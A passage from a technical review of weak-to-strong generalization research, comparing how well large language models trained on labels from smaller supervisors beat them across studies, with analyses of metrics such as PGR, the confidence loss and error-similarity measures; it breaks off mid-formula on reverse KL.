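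Part of the gain on chess also does not depend on the student being stronger. When OLMo2-1B supervised a fresh copy of itself, the copy scored 34.7%, about 6 points above its supervisor. Qwen3-0.6B gained nearly 4 points the same way. These supervisors had evidently not reached the limit for models of their size, so a larger student could beat them partly by making up for training they lacked. The open models also had a different starting point from the OpenAI models that Burns and colleagues used, which had seen chess games in pretraining. The large OpenAI models could already solve many puzzles without fine-tuning.

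In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B as a reward model on labels from Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen3-8B on labels from Qwen3-1.7B. They used six public datasets of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, with three seeds and rank-16 LoRA. They mainly studied how students do on other datasets, but they also tested each student on the kind of data it had trained on, where the gains could be small. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the naive Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points, which tied for the best result among the methods they tried.

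PGR is almost useless in some of these experiments. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5%. A gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 would give exactly that figure. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a method called SEAM had a PGR of −1,315.4%, which would fit a loss of 1.71 points over a gap of 0.13. If the gaps were that small, the 8-billion-parameter model had almost nothing to gain from true labels, and the experiments can't be used to test OpenAI's finding that students recover about 10% of the gap.

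A larger model may have little room to do better on human preference data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained students on 4,000 weakly labeled examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public human preference dataset. With ordinary cross-entropy, GPT-2 Medium reached 66.2% when supervised by the smallest GPT-2. Qwen-14B, about 40 times as large, reached 66.0% when supervised by Qwen-1.8B and 67.9% when supervised by Qwen-7B. The comparison covers only students, so it can't establish whether any of them beat its supervisor, but it suggests that size matters little on this dataset.

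### When weak labels make a strong model worse

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They used open models such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B as supervisors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini as students. The students are closed models, though OpenAI let customers fine-tune them through its servers, so the study is a test of the same idea on chat models rather than an open-model replication.

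In the simplest task, the student had to learn to talk like a pirate. Somerstep and colleagues told the weak models to answer general questions in that style, then fine-tuned the student on the answers without telling it what the style was. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 10 for style, which the supervisor is supposed to teach, and separately for content, which depends on what the student already knows.

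The weak supervisors' answers had the right style, pirate speech, but were often wrong. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon said John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. Students trained on such answers learned the style but became less accurate. Before training, GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct". After training on Falcon's answers, it greeted the user in pirate speech and promised to help, but gave no rhymes. Content scores fell well below those of the untrained student, and fell further when the supervisor was worse.

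The result was similar in mathematics, even though the supervisors there had first trained on correct solutions. Across two sets of word problems and three supervisors, naive fine-tuning never improved GPT-3.5 and often made it substantially worse.

In these tasks, a label is a written answer containing facts, reasoning and style. A wrong yes-or-no label contains only one piece of false information, and the student has to work out for itself why the answer might be yes. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing the whole written answer, word by word, so the student has no way to tell that it should learn the pirate talk but not the mistaken answer "John Wayne". A chat model can also answer the questions before fine-tuning, so training can do little to improve the content of its answers and can make it much worse.

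Somerstep and colleagues support this with a mathematical model in which fine-tuning fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength η pulls the student back toward its untrained state. If the weak labels are wrong in a consistent direction, the student's expected error has a lower limit:

error ≥ [1/(1 + η)]² × (weak bias) + [η/(1 + η)]² × (strong bias) + a term that is never negative

"Weak bias" is the squared bias of the supervisor, and "strong bias" is that of the student before training specifies its task. With η = 0, the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias, and with a very large η, it keeps its own. No value in between removes both. But at η = 1 the first two terms are only a quarter of each bias, so the limit can be lower than the supervisor's error, which means a student could still beat its supervisor even though it can't be perfect. If the weak labels contain random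 noise instead of a consistent bias, fitting them directly works in this model, although it takes more data.

As an alternative, Somerstep and colleagues had the strong model rewrite the labels. They showed it several weak answers as examples, asked it to answer each training question again, and then fine-tuned it on the new answers. They compared this with two methods from the original paper, using GPT-4o mini as the student. For bootstrapping, the weak model taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then taught GPT-4o mini. They couldn't use the confidence loss, because OpenAI's service doesn't allow customers to change the loss. Their stand-in was to include each question twice, once with the weak answer and once with the strong model's own. These are the average scores over four supervisors, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks:

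| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Doubled data | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

On TruthfulQA, bootstrapping and rewritten labels taught the style equally well, but the bootstrapped students scored much lower on content, so the pirate style itself doesn't explain the lower scores. Doubling the data protected content but taught much less of the style. The strong model's answers in the doubled data are fixed and always in the wrong style, so half of the examples teach the student not to talk like a pirate. The real confidence loss uses the student's current prediction, which can change during training, so this result is weak evidence about it.

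### Better than the supervisor, or better than before

Much of the disagreement comes from what the student is compared with. Burns and colleagues ask whether the student beats its supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student also beats the strong model as it was before training on weak supervision. A chat model that gets worse during this training can still beat its supervisor, so the results from Somerstep and colleagues don't contradict the positive PGRs from classification. They do show that a student with a positive PGR can be worse than the strong model it started from.

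The multiple-choice experiments in *Trust Functions* allow both tests on open models. The supervisors were small models with no task training, and scores are averages over five benchmarks. The supervisor OLMo2-1B scored 43.1%. The student OLMo2-13B scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after naive fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, and 81.2% with true labels. This gives a PGR of 0.83, but the student had nearly all of its lead over the supervisor before training. Training on weak labels closed 12% of the gap between the student's untrained score and its score with true labels.

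The weak labels were more useful to the Qwen students. Qwen3-14B rose from 79.4% to 86.0% when trained on labels from Qwen3-0.6B, against a ceiling of 87.0%. All six students larger than their supervisors passed Somerstep and colleagues' stricter test, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the question format, because OLMo2-1B also rose from 43.1% to 49.0% when trained on its own answers.

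*Trust Functions* reports a gain even in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 had lost accuracy. Its students were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own solutions and is rewarded according to the final answer, so they did not have to imitate a weak model's reasoning. On AIME, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with unfiltered labels from Qwen3-1.7B, which itself solved only 4.3%. With labels from an untrained copy of itself, which solved more than four times as many problems as Qwen3-1.7B, it reached 26.8%. Because the stronger supervisor made less than one point of difference, most of the improvement probably came from practice at solving problems and not from information in the weak model's labels.

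## Which model pairs and tasks give larger gains

Students usually outperform their supervisors, but the margin varies widely. In the naive fine-tuning experiments above, it was about 10 points on SciQ and 1.5 points on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Burns and colleagues also saw large differences between tasks and could not explain them. Later researchers have looked for properties of the two models that predict the gain, ideally before the student trains on any weak labels.

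### Twelve pairs on fifteen tasks

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the original language tasks, which makes 180 runs. Their setup follows EleutherAI's replication, and they used the confidence loss throughout, so these are not results for naive fine-tuning. The averages over all runs were:

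| Model | Accuracy | Lead over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 75.1% | 0 |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 points |
| Trained student | 82.5% | 7.4 points |
| Ceiling | 86.3% | 11.2 points |

The average supervisor was 4.1 points better than the untrained student, so a student that only learned to copy its supervisor would have gained 4.1 points. The students gained 3.3 points more. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was 7.1 points, which gives a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46. This is a ratio of averages. The median PGR over the 15 tasks would be a fairer comparison with OpenAI's figures, and it could be quite different.

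### Errors that two models share

Goel and colleagues suspected that a student gains more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own. Such a supervisor should make different mistakes from the student. Counting how often two models agree is not enough to measure this difference, because two models that are nearly always right will agree on most questions even if their mistakes differ.

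Their measure therefore starts from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Take two models that answer 80% and 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 56% of the questions and both wrong on 6%, so they will agree on 62%. If they actually agree on 81%, their similarity is

(0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.5

A similarity of 0 means the models share as many errors as expected from their accuracies, and a negative value means they share fewer. The full measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities.

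Goel and colleagues calculated how similar each supervisor was to the untrained student on validation questions, then trained the student and measured how much its score improved. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, so students tended to improve more when they shared fewer errors with their supervisors. The correlation weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the untrained student.

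Judging by the squared correlations, similarity alone accounts for 72% of the variation in improvement but only 12% of the variation that the accuracy difference leaves unexplained, so it adds little for anyone who already knows how accurate the two models are. Much of the raw correlation may arise simply because students learn more from supervisors much more accurate than they are.

Part of the raw correlation follows from how the measure works. An untrained student that cannot do a task might give both answers a probability of 0.5 every time. Its similarity to any supervisor is then exactly 0. It can also improve a lot from training, even if it only learns to copy the supervisor.

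The remaining correlation of −0.35 is less certain than Goel and colleagues' p-value (below 0.01) suggests. It would be very strong evidence if the 180 runs were independent, but they share 15 tasks. If differences between tasks produce most of the correlation, the data are closer to 15 independent observations, and chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in five. Controlling for the accuracy difference also doesn't control for the student's room to improve. A student at 55% with a supervisor at 60% has more room than one at 90% with a supervisor at 95%, though the difference is 5 points in both cases.

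The result is more useful for predicting which tasks will give large gains than for choosing a supervisor, because Goel and colleagues tried only four supervisors, all of similar size. They also say they have not shown that dissimilar errors cause the gain. This is hard to test because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to its partner without making it worse.

If dissimilar errors do help, future models may benefit less. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it. However, the compared models were roughly equal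 in accuracy, while a weak supervisor and a strong student differ by design, so the trend might not hold for them.

### Questions that only one model gets right

Burns and colleagues explain weak-to-strong generalization as elicitation, meaning that the weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. Goel and colleagues argue that the student also learns new things from its supervisor, which they call complementary knowledge. To separate the two effects, they divided the test questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were each right or wrong.

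The students' accuracy was 71.9% on questions that only the ceiling model (the strong model trained on true labels) got right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, because the students couldn't have reached these answers by imitating the supervisor, which got the questions wrong. The students' accuracy was 42.2% on questions that only the supervisor got right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, because the strong model got these questions wrong even after training on true labels.

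The two groups differ greatly in size. Goel and colleagues also report a combined score, which counts a question as correct if either the supervisor or the ceiling model got it right. This score is 89.2%, which is 14.1 points above the untrained student. Subtracting the ceiling's 86.3% leaves 2.9% of questions that only the supervisor got right, and subtracting the supervisor's 79.2% leaves 10.0% that only the ceiling model got right. So the supervisor-only questions contribute about 1.2 points to the students' accuracy, and the ceiling-only questions about 7.2 points. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying averages over tasks of different difficulty. By this count, elicitation contributes about six times as much as complementary knowledge, though Goel and colleagues write in their abstract that complementary knowledge plays "a crucial role" in the gains.

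Even the 1.2 points may not all come from the supervisor. When the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree on a yes-or-no question, the student must agree with one of them. In these cases, the students agreed with the supervisor on 42.2% of the questions it got right and 28.1% of those it got wrong. The difference could mean that they learned something from the supervisor. But the ceiling model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, and a second ceiling model, trained on true labels with a different seed, would get some of them right without seeing any weak labels. Comparing the students with this second model would show how much of the 42.2% is due to the supervisor.

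Goel and colleagues conclude that students could in principle exceed the ceiling and reach the combined score. Measured against the combined score of 89.2% instead of the ceiling of 86.3%, the average student recovered 3.3 of 10.0 points, so its PGR would be 0.33 instead of 0.46.

The combined score is a very generous limit, though. To reach it, a student would have to pick the correct answer whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling model had it. Any two imperfect models also have a combined score above their individual ones. Two ceiling models that each score 86.3% and disagree on 6% of the questions would have a combined score of 89.3%, with no weak supervisor involved. The evidence does support the more modest point that the ceiling comes from one way of training on true labels, and that a student can be right where the ceiling model is wrong.

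### How much pretraining the student needs

Like Burns and colleagues, EleutherAI attributes the effect to what the student learned in pretraining. If they are right, a large model with very little pretraining should fail to beat its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. The researchers used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with one-billion-parameter models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B as supervisors.

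Both tasks were reward modeling, one on helpfulness data from HH-RLHF and the other on a harmlessness dataset called CAI-Harmless. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with true labels, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing. The researchers trained every student for one epoch and averaged the results over five seeds.

Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not beat their supervisor. With later checkpoints, student accuracy rose above the supervisor's, then leveled off and fluctuated. The same pattern appeared with OLMo and on both datasets.

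For Pythia, the change came very early. Its developers saved checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The fifteenth checkpoint is therefore from step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through pretraining. A student would need more pretraining to overtake a better supervisor, so this isn't a general threshold.

The sharpness of the change is harder to judge. The researchers call it a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as freezing, but they also write that performance "progressively improves" before it levels off. Their evidence is the shape of the accuracy curves, which depends on what the horizontal axis measures. The first 11 Pythia checkpoints cover only 512 steps, so a curve plotted by checkpoint number looks quite different from one plotted by training step.

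The paper also offers a mathematical model in which pretraining starts the student close enough to the true task that the useful part of the weak labels outweighs the supervisor's bias. In this model, a student that starts from a random initialization learns almost nothing, even from true labels.

The researchers then looked for something in the checkpoints that would predict how well the students did. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activations and compare it with a cutoff. If a probe trained on true labels can tell good replies from bad ones, the model already represents the difference in a form that is easy to read off. For the first 50 checkpoints, they compared students' accuracy with the accuracy of probes on the final layer, and separately with the model's evaluation loss, the standard measure of progress in pretraining.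 The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit explains:

| Student and dataset | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The researchers' conclusion that probes are substantially better predictors than loss holds for Pythia, but the results for OLMo depend on the measure. On HH-RLHF, probes and loss had almost the same R², but probes had the stronger rank correlation, which compares only the order of the checkpoints (0.66, against 0.49 for loss, ignoring sign). On CAI-Harmless, probes had the higher R² but the weaker rank correlation (0.39 against 0.47).

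A high correlation is also less surprising here because probe accuracy and student accuracy both rise early in pretraining, and because the students were similar to probes. According to the paper's main text, the researchers froze the pretrained model and added a linear layer on top, so a student differed from a probe mainly in learning from weak labels. Probe accuracy may predict student accuracy less well when training changes the whole model.

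### Forecasting the student's error from representations

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) looked for a predictor that, unlike linear probes, doesn't need true labels for the task. They kept the strong model fixed and tried to predict which of many weak models would train the best student.

Their theory is about which of the supervisor's errors a student will copy. In their simplest example, the task is to predict a number y. The strong model's representation of each input contains y itself, along with a great deal of random noise. The weak model's representation contains only a mixture of y and an unrelated quantity z, and η is the share of the mixture's variance that comes from y. After training on true labels, the supervisor predicts

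ηy + √(η(1 − η)) × z

If y and z both have variance 1, the supervisor's expected squared error is 1 − η. The student can't represent z in a way that carries over to new inputs, so it learns only the ηy part, and its error is (1 − η)². With η = 0.6, the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16. The student drops the random part of the supervisor's error but copies the supervisor's tendency to predict values too close to zero.

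The student drops the random part even though it reproduces the weak labels almost perfectly on its training data. It uses the noise in its representation to memorize the leftover errors, and this memorization has almost no effect on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. A student can therefore fit its supervisor's mistakes in training without repeating all of them on the test.

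"Larger gains" can mean a higher PGR or a larger reduction in error, and in this example the two are greatest for different model pairs. The ceiling's error is close to zero, so a PGR calculated from squared error is (0.4 − 0.16)/0.4, or 0.6. In general this PGR equals η, so better supervisors always give a higher PGR. But the reduction in error is η(1 − η), which is greatest at η = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the supervisor becomes perfect.

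For real models, Xue and colleagues start from a table K, which holds the inner product of the representations of every two training inputs and so records how alike the model's representations of them are. With n inputs, they calculate

P = (K/n) × (K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β is a positive number. Applied to a set of labels, P keeps the patterns that the model can easily express and shrinks the others, and a larger β shrinks them more. With P_w for the weak model and P_s for the strong one, the predictor is the size of

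P_s × (I − P_w)

This product picks out the label patterns that the strong model can learn and the weak model can't. Its size is measured by the operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a set of labels. A small norm means that the weak model can express nearly everything the strong model can, so the student should have low error. Calculating the norm requires the inputs but no labels.

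Xue and colleagues tested the predictor in three settings:

| Strong model | Weak models | Tasks | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a chemistry model | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two ETHICS datasets | Final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon reviews, Cosmos QA | Whole model |

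The predictor correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings. It also worked where model size was a poor guide to that error, as it was among the smaller supervisors in the Qwen experiments. Size was also unreliable in the chemistry experiments, where some supervisors with longer pretraining trained better students than supervisors twice as wide.

The reported correlations for Qwen are probably too optimistic, because Xue and colleagues tuned the predictor's settings on each dataset, choosing from 98 combinations, and reported the best result. The settings are β, which can differ between the weak and strong models, and a cutoff for ignoring minor parts of the representation. In the other experiments, they used one group of settings for all three chemistry datasets and one for both embedding datasets. For Qwen, they also used activations from all layers, after finding that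 the final layer worked less well.

Finding the best combination of settings requires the students' true errors, which nobody would have when making a real forecast. Xue and colleagues also report results for other settings, and even the worst combination gave a rank correlation of around 0.6 on each of the three Qwen datasets. With 28 supervisors, chance would produce a correlation that strong less than once in a thousand tries. The predictor therefore contains information about the student's error, but someone using it on a new task should expect a correlation between 0.6 and the published figures.

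Xue and colleagues' predictor forecasts the student's error, not its PGR or its lead over the supervisor. The supervisor's own accuracy is an obvious alternative predictor, because a better supervisor usually trains a better student when the strong model is fixed. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, which also used Qwen-7B and SciQ, ranking the five supervisors by accuracy gives the same order as ranking their students. Supervisor accuracy is also easy to measure, because the supervisor trains on true labels and researchers can hold some back for a test. Xue and colleagues compare their predictor with model size and with the number of dimensions in the representation, but these comparisons don't show whether it predicts better than supervisor accuracy.

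*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), another theoretical paper, also treats the similarity between the two models' representations as a key influence on the gain. In one of its examples, the task is to tell cows from camels in photographs. A strong model that has learned where the animals live can represent "typical background" very compactly, while a weak model without that knowledge needs a more complicated representation.

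The theory of Xue and colleagues favors supervisors that can express most of what the strong model can, while Goel and colleagues saw the largest gains when the two models had little in common. Both findings could hold, though they seem to conflict, because the studies measured different things. Goel and colleagues compared the errors of a fine-tuned supervisor with those of an untrained student, and measured how much the student improved. Xue and colleagues compared what the two models could learn to express, and measured how many errors the student still made after training. For example, a supervisor with 90% accuracy and a student that starts at 55% could fit both accounts. The two would share few errors at the start, and the student would improve a great deal and finish with a low error rate.

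## The confidence loss and other changes to the training objective

OpenAI's highest figure for language tasks, a median PGR of nearly 80%, came from students trained with the confidence loss. Tests on open models have found much smaller gains from this loss, and sometimes none. Several groups have tried other ways to stop the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes.

### How the confidence loss works

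Cross-entropy, written CE(student, target), is lowest when the student's probability equals the target. In naive fine-tuning, the target is the weak label. Burns and colleagues added a second term, in which the target is the student's own current prediction, hardened (rounded to 0 or 1):

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, hardened student prediction)

The number α sets the weight of the second term. The formula is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target:

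target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened student prediction

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, while the student gives it 0.8. The student's hardened prediction is 1, so the target depends on α as follows:

| α | Target | Push on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.30 | 0.50 down |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.36 down |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 down |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.025 up |

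The push is the difference between the student's prediction and the target. It equals the size of the gradient on the student's raw output, before the model converts that output to a probability.

Naive fine-tuning pushes the student toward 0.3, where it would agree with its supervisor. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but still disagrees. If the rounding cutoff is 0.5 and α is at least 0.5, the target is never on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's prediction, however confident the supervisor is. The student's answer to that question can then change only as a side effect of training on other examples.

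The confidence loss helps the student keep its disagreements with the supervisor, whether the student is right or wrong. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the student is right in most disagreements only if it is more accurate than the supervisor overall. The second term should therefore help a student that is already better than its supervisor, and may harm one that isn't.

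This is a reason to introduce the second term gradually. Burns and colleagues increased α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, then held it there. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

A student could also satisfy the second term by confidently answering "correct" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the cutoff so that exactly half of the predictions in each batch of 32 examples round to 1. If all 32 predictions lie between 0.6 and 0.9, the 16 lowest still round to 0. This assumes that half of the answers are correct, which is true for these datasets because the researchers balanced them. This cutoff had little effect for most model pairs and datasets, but it improved results significantly in a few settings.

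Burns and colleagues also have evidence that the loss works as intended. Students trained with it agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, using true labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points for naive students, but by only about 5 points for students trained with the confidence loss. The latter gained less because they had overfitted less to the weak labels.

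### Differences between implementations

Four later studies on open models used different versions of this loss. One is the paper on Bregman divergences by Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied self-improvement).

| Study | Maximum α | Warm-up | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students | First 20% of training | Top half of each batch becomes 1 |
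| EleutherAI | 0.5 | None described | Cutoff at the median of the last 32 predictions |
| Cui and colleagues | A preset value | Linear | Most probable class |
| Yao and colleagues | 0.2 | None described | A cutoff |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.5 or 0.75 | First 20%, first 50% or all of training | Top half of each batch becomes 1 |

Some of the differences probably arose for practical reasons. EleutherAI processed one example at a time to save memory, so it could not rank a whole batch and used a running median instead.

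The choice of α matters more. Yao and colleagues picked 0.2 because they worried that the second term would be unstable in their batches of 16. But at 0.2 the target in the example above is 0.44, which still favors the supervisor's answer. When the student answers yes, the target favors that answer only if the weak label is above 0.375, so the loss protects the student only against unsure supervisors. A small effect at α = 0.2 is therefore weak evidence about the effect at 0.5 or 0.75.

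The formula in the paper by Xu and colleagues reverses the warm-up, though this may just be a misprint. As printed, the weight on the weak labels rises from zero, so the student would start by training entirely on its own predictions. Those first predictions would be close to random guesses because the students had a randomly initialized output layer. OpenAI avoided this by starting the output layer from the weights its models already used for the tokens "0" and "1".

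### EleutherAI's comparison on 21 datasets

EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with plain cross-entropy for its Llama 3 student on the 21 datasets that were not saturated. The confidence loss did better on 16. A one-sided paired t-test on the differences gave p = 0.135, and a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.079. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a positive effect was weak.

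A third test, the sign test, looks more favorable, though EleutherAI doesn't report it. It counts wins and ignores the size of the differences. If both losses were equally good, each dataset would be a coin toss, and the chance of 16 or more wins out of 21 would be about 0.013 (27,896/2,097,152).

The three p-values can differ this much if the confidence loss produced many small gains and a few larger declines. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 21 for the largest. If the five declines had been typical in size, their average rank would have been 11 and the p-value about 0.02. A p-value of 0.079 implies an average rank of about 15, so the declines were larger than most of the gains. The t-test uses the actual sizes, so large declines count against the method even more.

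The t-test result also shows that the average gain was small, about a quarter of its standard deviation across datasets. If the true gain is that size, a test would need about 100 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

So the confidence loss may well help on most datasets of this kind, but it's much less clear that it raises the average score. The low p-value of the sign test isn't a reason to give it more weight than the other two tests. All three tests treat the datasets as independent, although two of the datasets are versions of SciQ. Some of the 16 wins could also be due to seed noise.

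EleutherAI may have underestimated the benefit by using ROC AUC. Rounding half of the student's predictions to 0 discourages it from labeling answers correct too often, which can raise accuracy without changing ROC AUC.

### Entropy, window and product losses

EleutherAI tried two other losses. The first keeps the student's prediction soft instead of rounding it, which turns the second term into a penalty on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the student is:

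loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × entropy of the student's prediction

When the student assigns a probability of 0.8, the entropy term pushes it upward about as hard as the hardened term does (0.22, compared with 0.20, before weighting by α). At 0.55, however, the hardened term pushes upward by 0.45 and the entropy term by only 0.05. The entropy penalty therefore reinforces predictions that are already fairly confident, while the hardened version also turns slight leanings into confident predictions.

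The second alternative, the confidence-window loss, uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips every example on which the student is already confident. EleutherAI set the confidence threshold at the median confidence of the weak labels. If that median is 0.8, the student doesn't train on examples to which it gives a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. This prevents the supervisor from directly correcting the student's confident predictions, whether or not they are right.

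Neither loss was convincingly better than cross-entropy. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models.

Burns and colleagues tried similar ideas before choosing their final version. An entropy loss and a squared loss that rewards predictions far from 0.5 helped in early tests with linear probes. When they fine-tuned the whole model, both generally did worse than the hardened version.

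They also tested a product loss, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the supervisor assigns "correct" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.8, the products are 0.24 for "correct" and 0.14 for "incorrect", so the target for "correct" is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. This loss doesn't need a cutoff based on other examples, which could make it easier to use for written answers. In early experiments, it consistently beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss.

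### Tests with repeated runs

Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence in favor of the confidence loss on open models. They trained students with and without it, using three seeds each, on SciQ and on CosmosQA, a reading test that requires common sense. These are the PGRs with their standard deviations:

| Task and supervisor | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 Large | 0.503 ± 0.034 | 0.614 ± 0.029 |
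| SciQ, OPT-1.3B | 0.541 ± 0.026 | 0.714 ± 0.058 |
| SciQ, Pythia-1.4B | 0.421 ± 0.042 | 0.507 ± 0.042 |
| SciQ, BLOOM-1B1 | 0.556 ± 0.087 | 0.677 ± 0.049 |
| SciQ, TinyLlama | 0.603 ± 0.024 | 0.643 ± 0.030 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 Large | 0.077 ± 0.032 | 0.073 ± 0.032 |
| CosmosQA, OPT-1.3B | 0.218 ± 0.022 | 0.304 ± 0.044 |
| CosmosQA, Pythia-1.4B | 0.162 ± 0.052 | 0.399 ± 0.009 |

On SciQ, the average PGR rose with all five supervisors, by a mean of 0.11, and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 3.4 points. The results on CosmosQA were mixed. The gain with Pythia-1.4B was well above the noise. The gain with OPT-1.3B was 0.086, but with three runs per method, the 95% confidence interval was about 0 to 0.18. There was no gain with GPT-2 Large.

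The CosmosQA results fit the idea that the confidence loss helps students that are already better than their supervisors. Without it, GPT-2 Large's student led its supervisor by only 1.0 point of accuracy, while the other two students led by 4.5 and 3.1 points. A student that barely beats its supervisor is right in only slightly more than half of their disagreements, so keeping its own answers in those cases adds little accuracy. However, the size of the lead doesn't predict the size of the gain, since TinyLlama's student led by about 10 points on SciQ and gained the least.

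On slot filling, where the naive students had small leads or none, the confidence loss lowered the average score with four of the five supervisors. The drops were 0.6 to 1.4 points, with standard deviations of up to 2.2 points, so no single drop is convincing. The average rose with the fifth supervisor, OPT-1.3B, but its naive students' scores varied so much that the apparent gain means little. The loss also works differently in this task because the student chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of many thousands, rather than choosing between two classes, and OpenAI's balancing method is practical only when there are few classes.

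The effect of the confidence term can also depend on the loss it is added to. Cui and colleagues developed a Bayesian loss for students with several supervisors. The student predicts a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single probability, which lets it represent how much evidence it has for an answer. With three supervisors on CosmosQA, adding the confidence term to this loss raised average PGR from 0.247 ± 0.033 to 0.571 ± 0.025, the largest gain in any of their classification experiments. On slot filling with five supervisors, the term lowered PGR from 0.606 to 0.328 when added to the average of the ordinary losses, but not when added to the Bayesian loss (0.627 without the term and 0.668 with it).

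The two remaining tests use public preference data. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless with three seeds and α set to 0.2, and found a slight improvement. Xu and colleagues compared the confidence loss with cross-entropy for six model pairs on each of two datasets, with students as large as Qwen-14B. The confidence loss did better for all six pairs on HH-RLHF, by an average of 0.6 points, but worse for five of the six on CAI-Harmless.

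Even 7 wins in 12 is less impressive than it looks, because Xu and colleagues reported the best of six settings of the confidence loss but list no such search for cross-entropy. If all seven versions were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of the six would beat cross-entropy six times out of seven, or in about 10 of 12 comparisons. These results give no reason to expect the confidence loss to help with preference data, where OpenAI had also found that it didn't work.

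### Reverse KL

Yao and colleagues propose changing the first term of the loss, the one that compares the student with the weak label. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order in which it compares them. The forward version weights the differences by the supervisor's probabilities and trains the student in the same way as cross-entropy. The reverse version weights them by the student's. For a student probability f and a weak label w, reverse KL is

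f × log(f/w) + (1 − f) × log((1 − f)/(1 − w))

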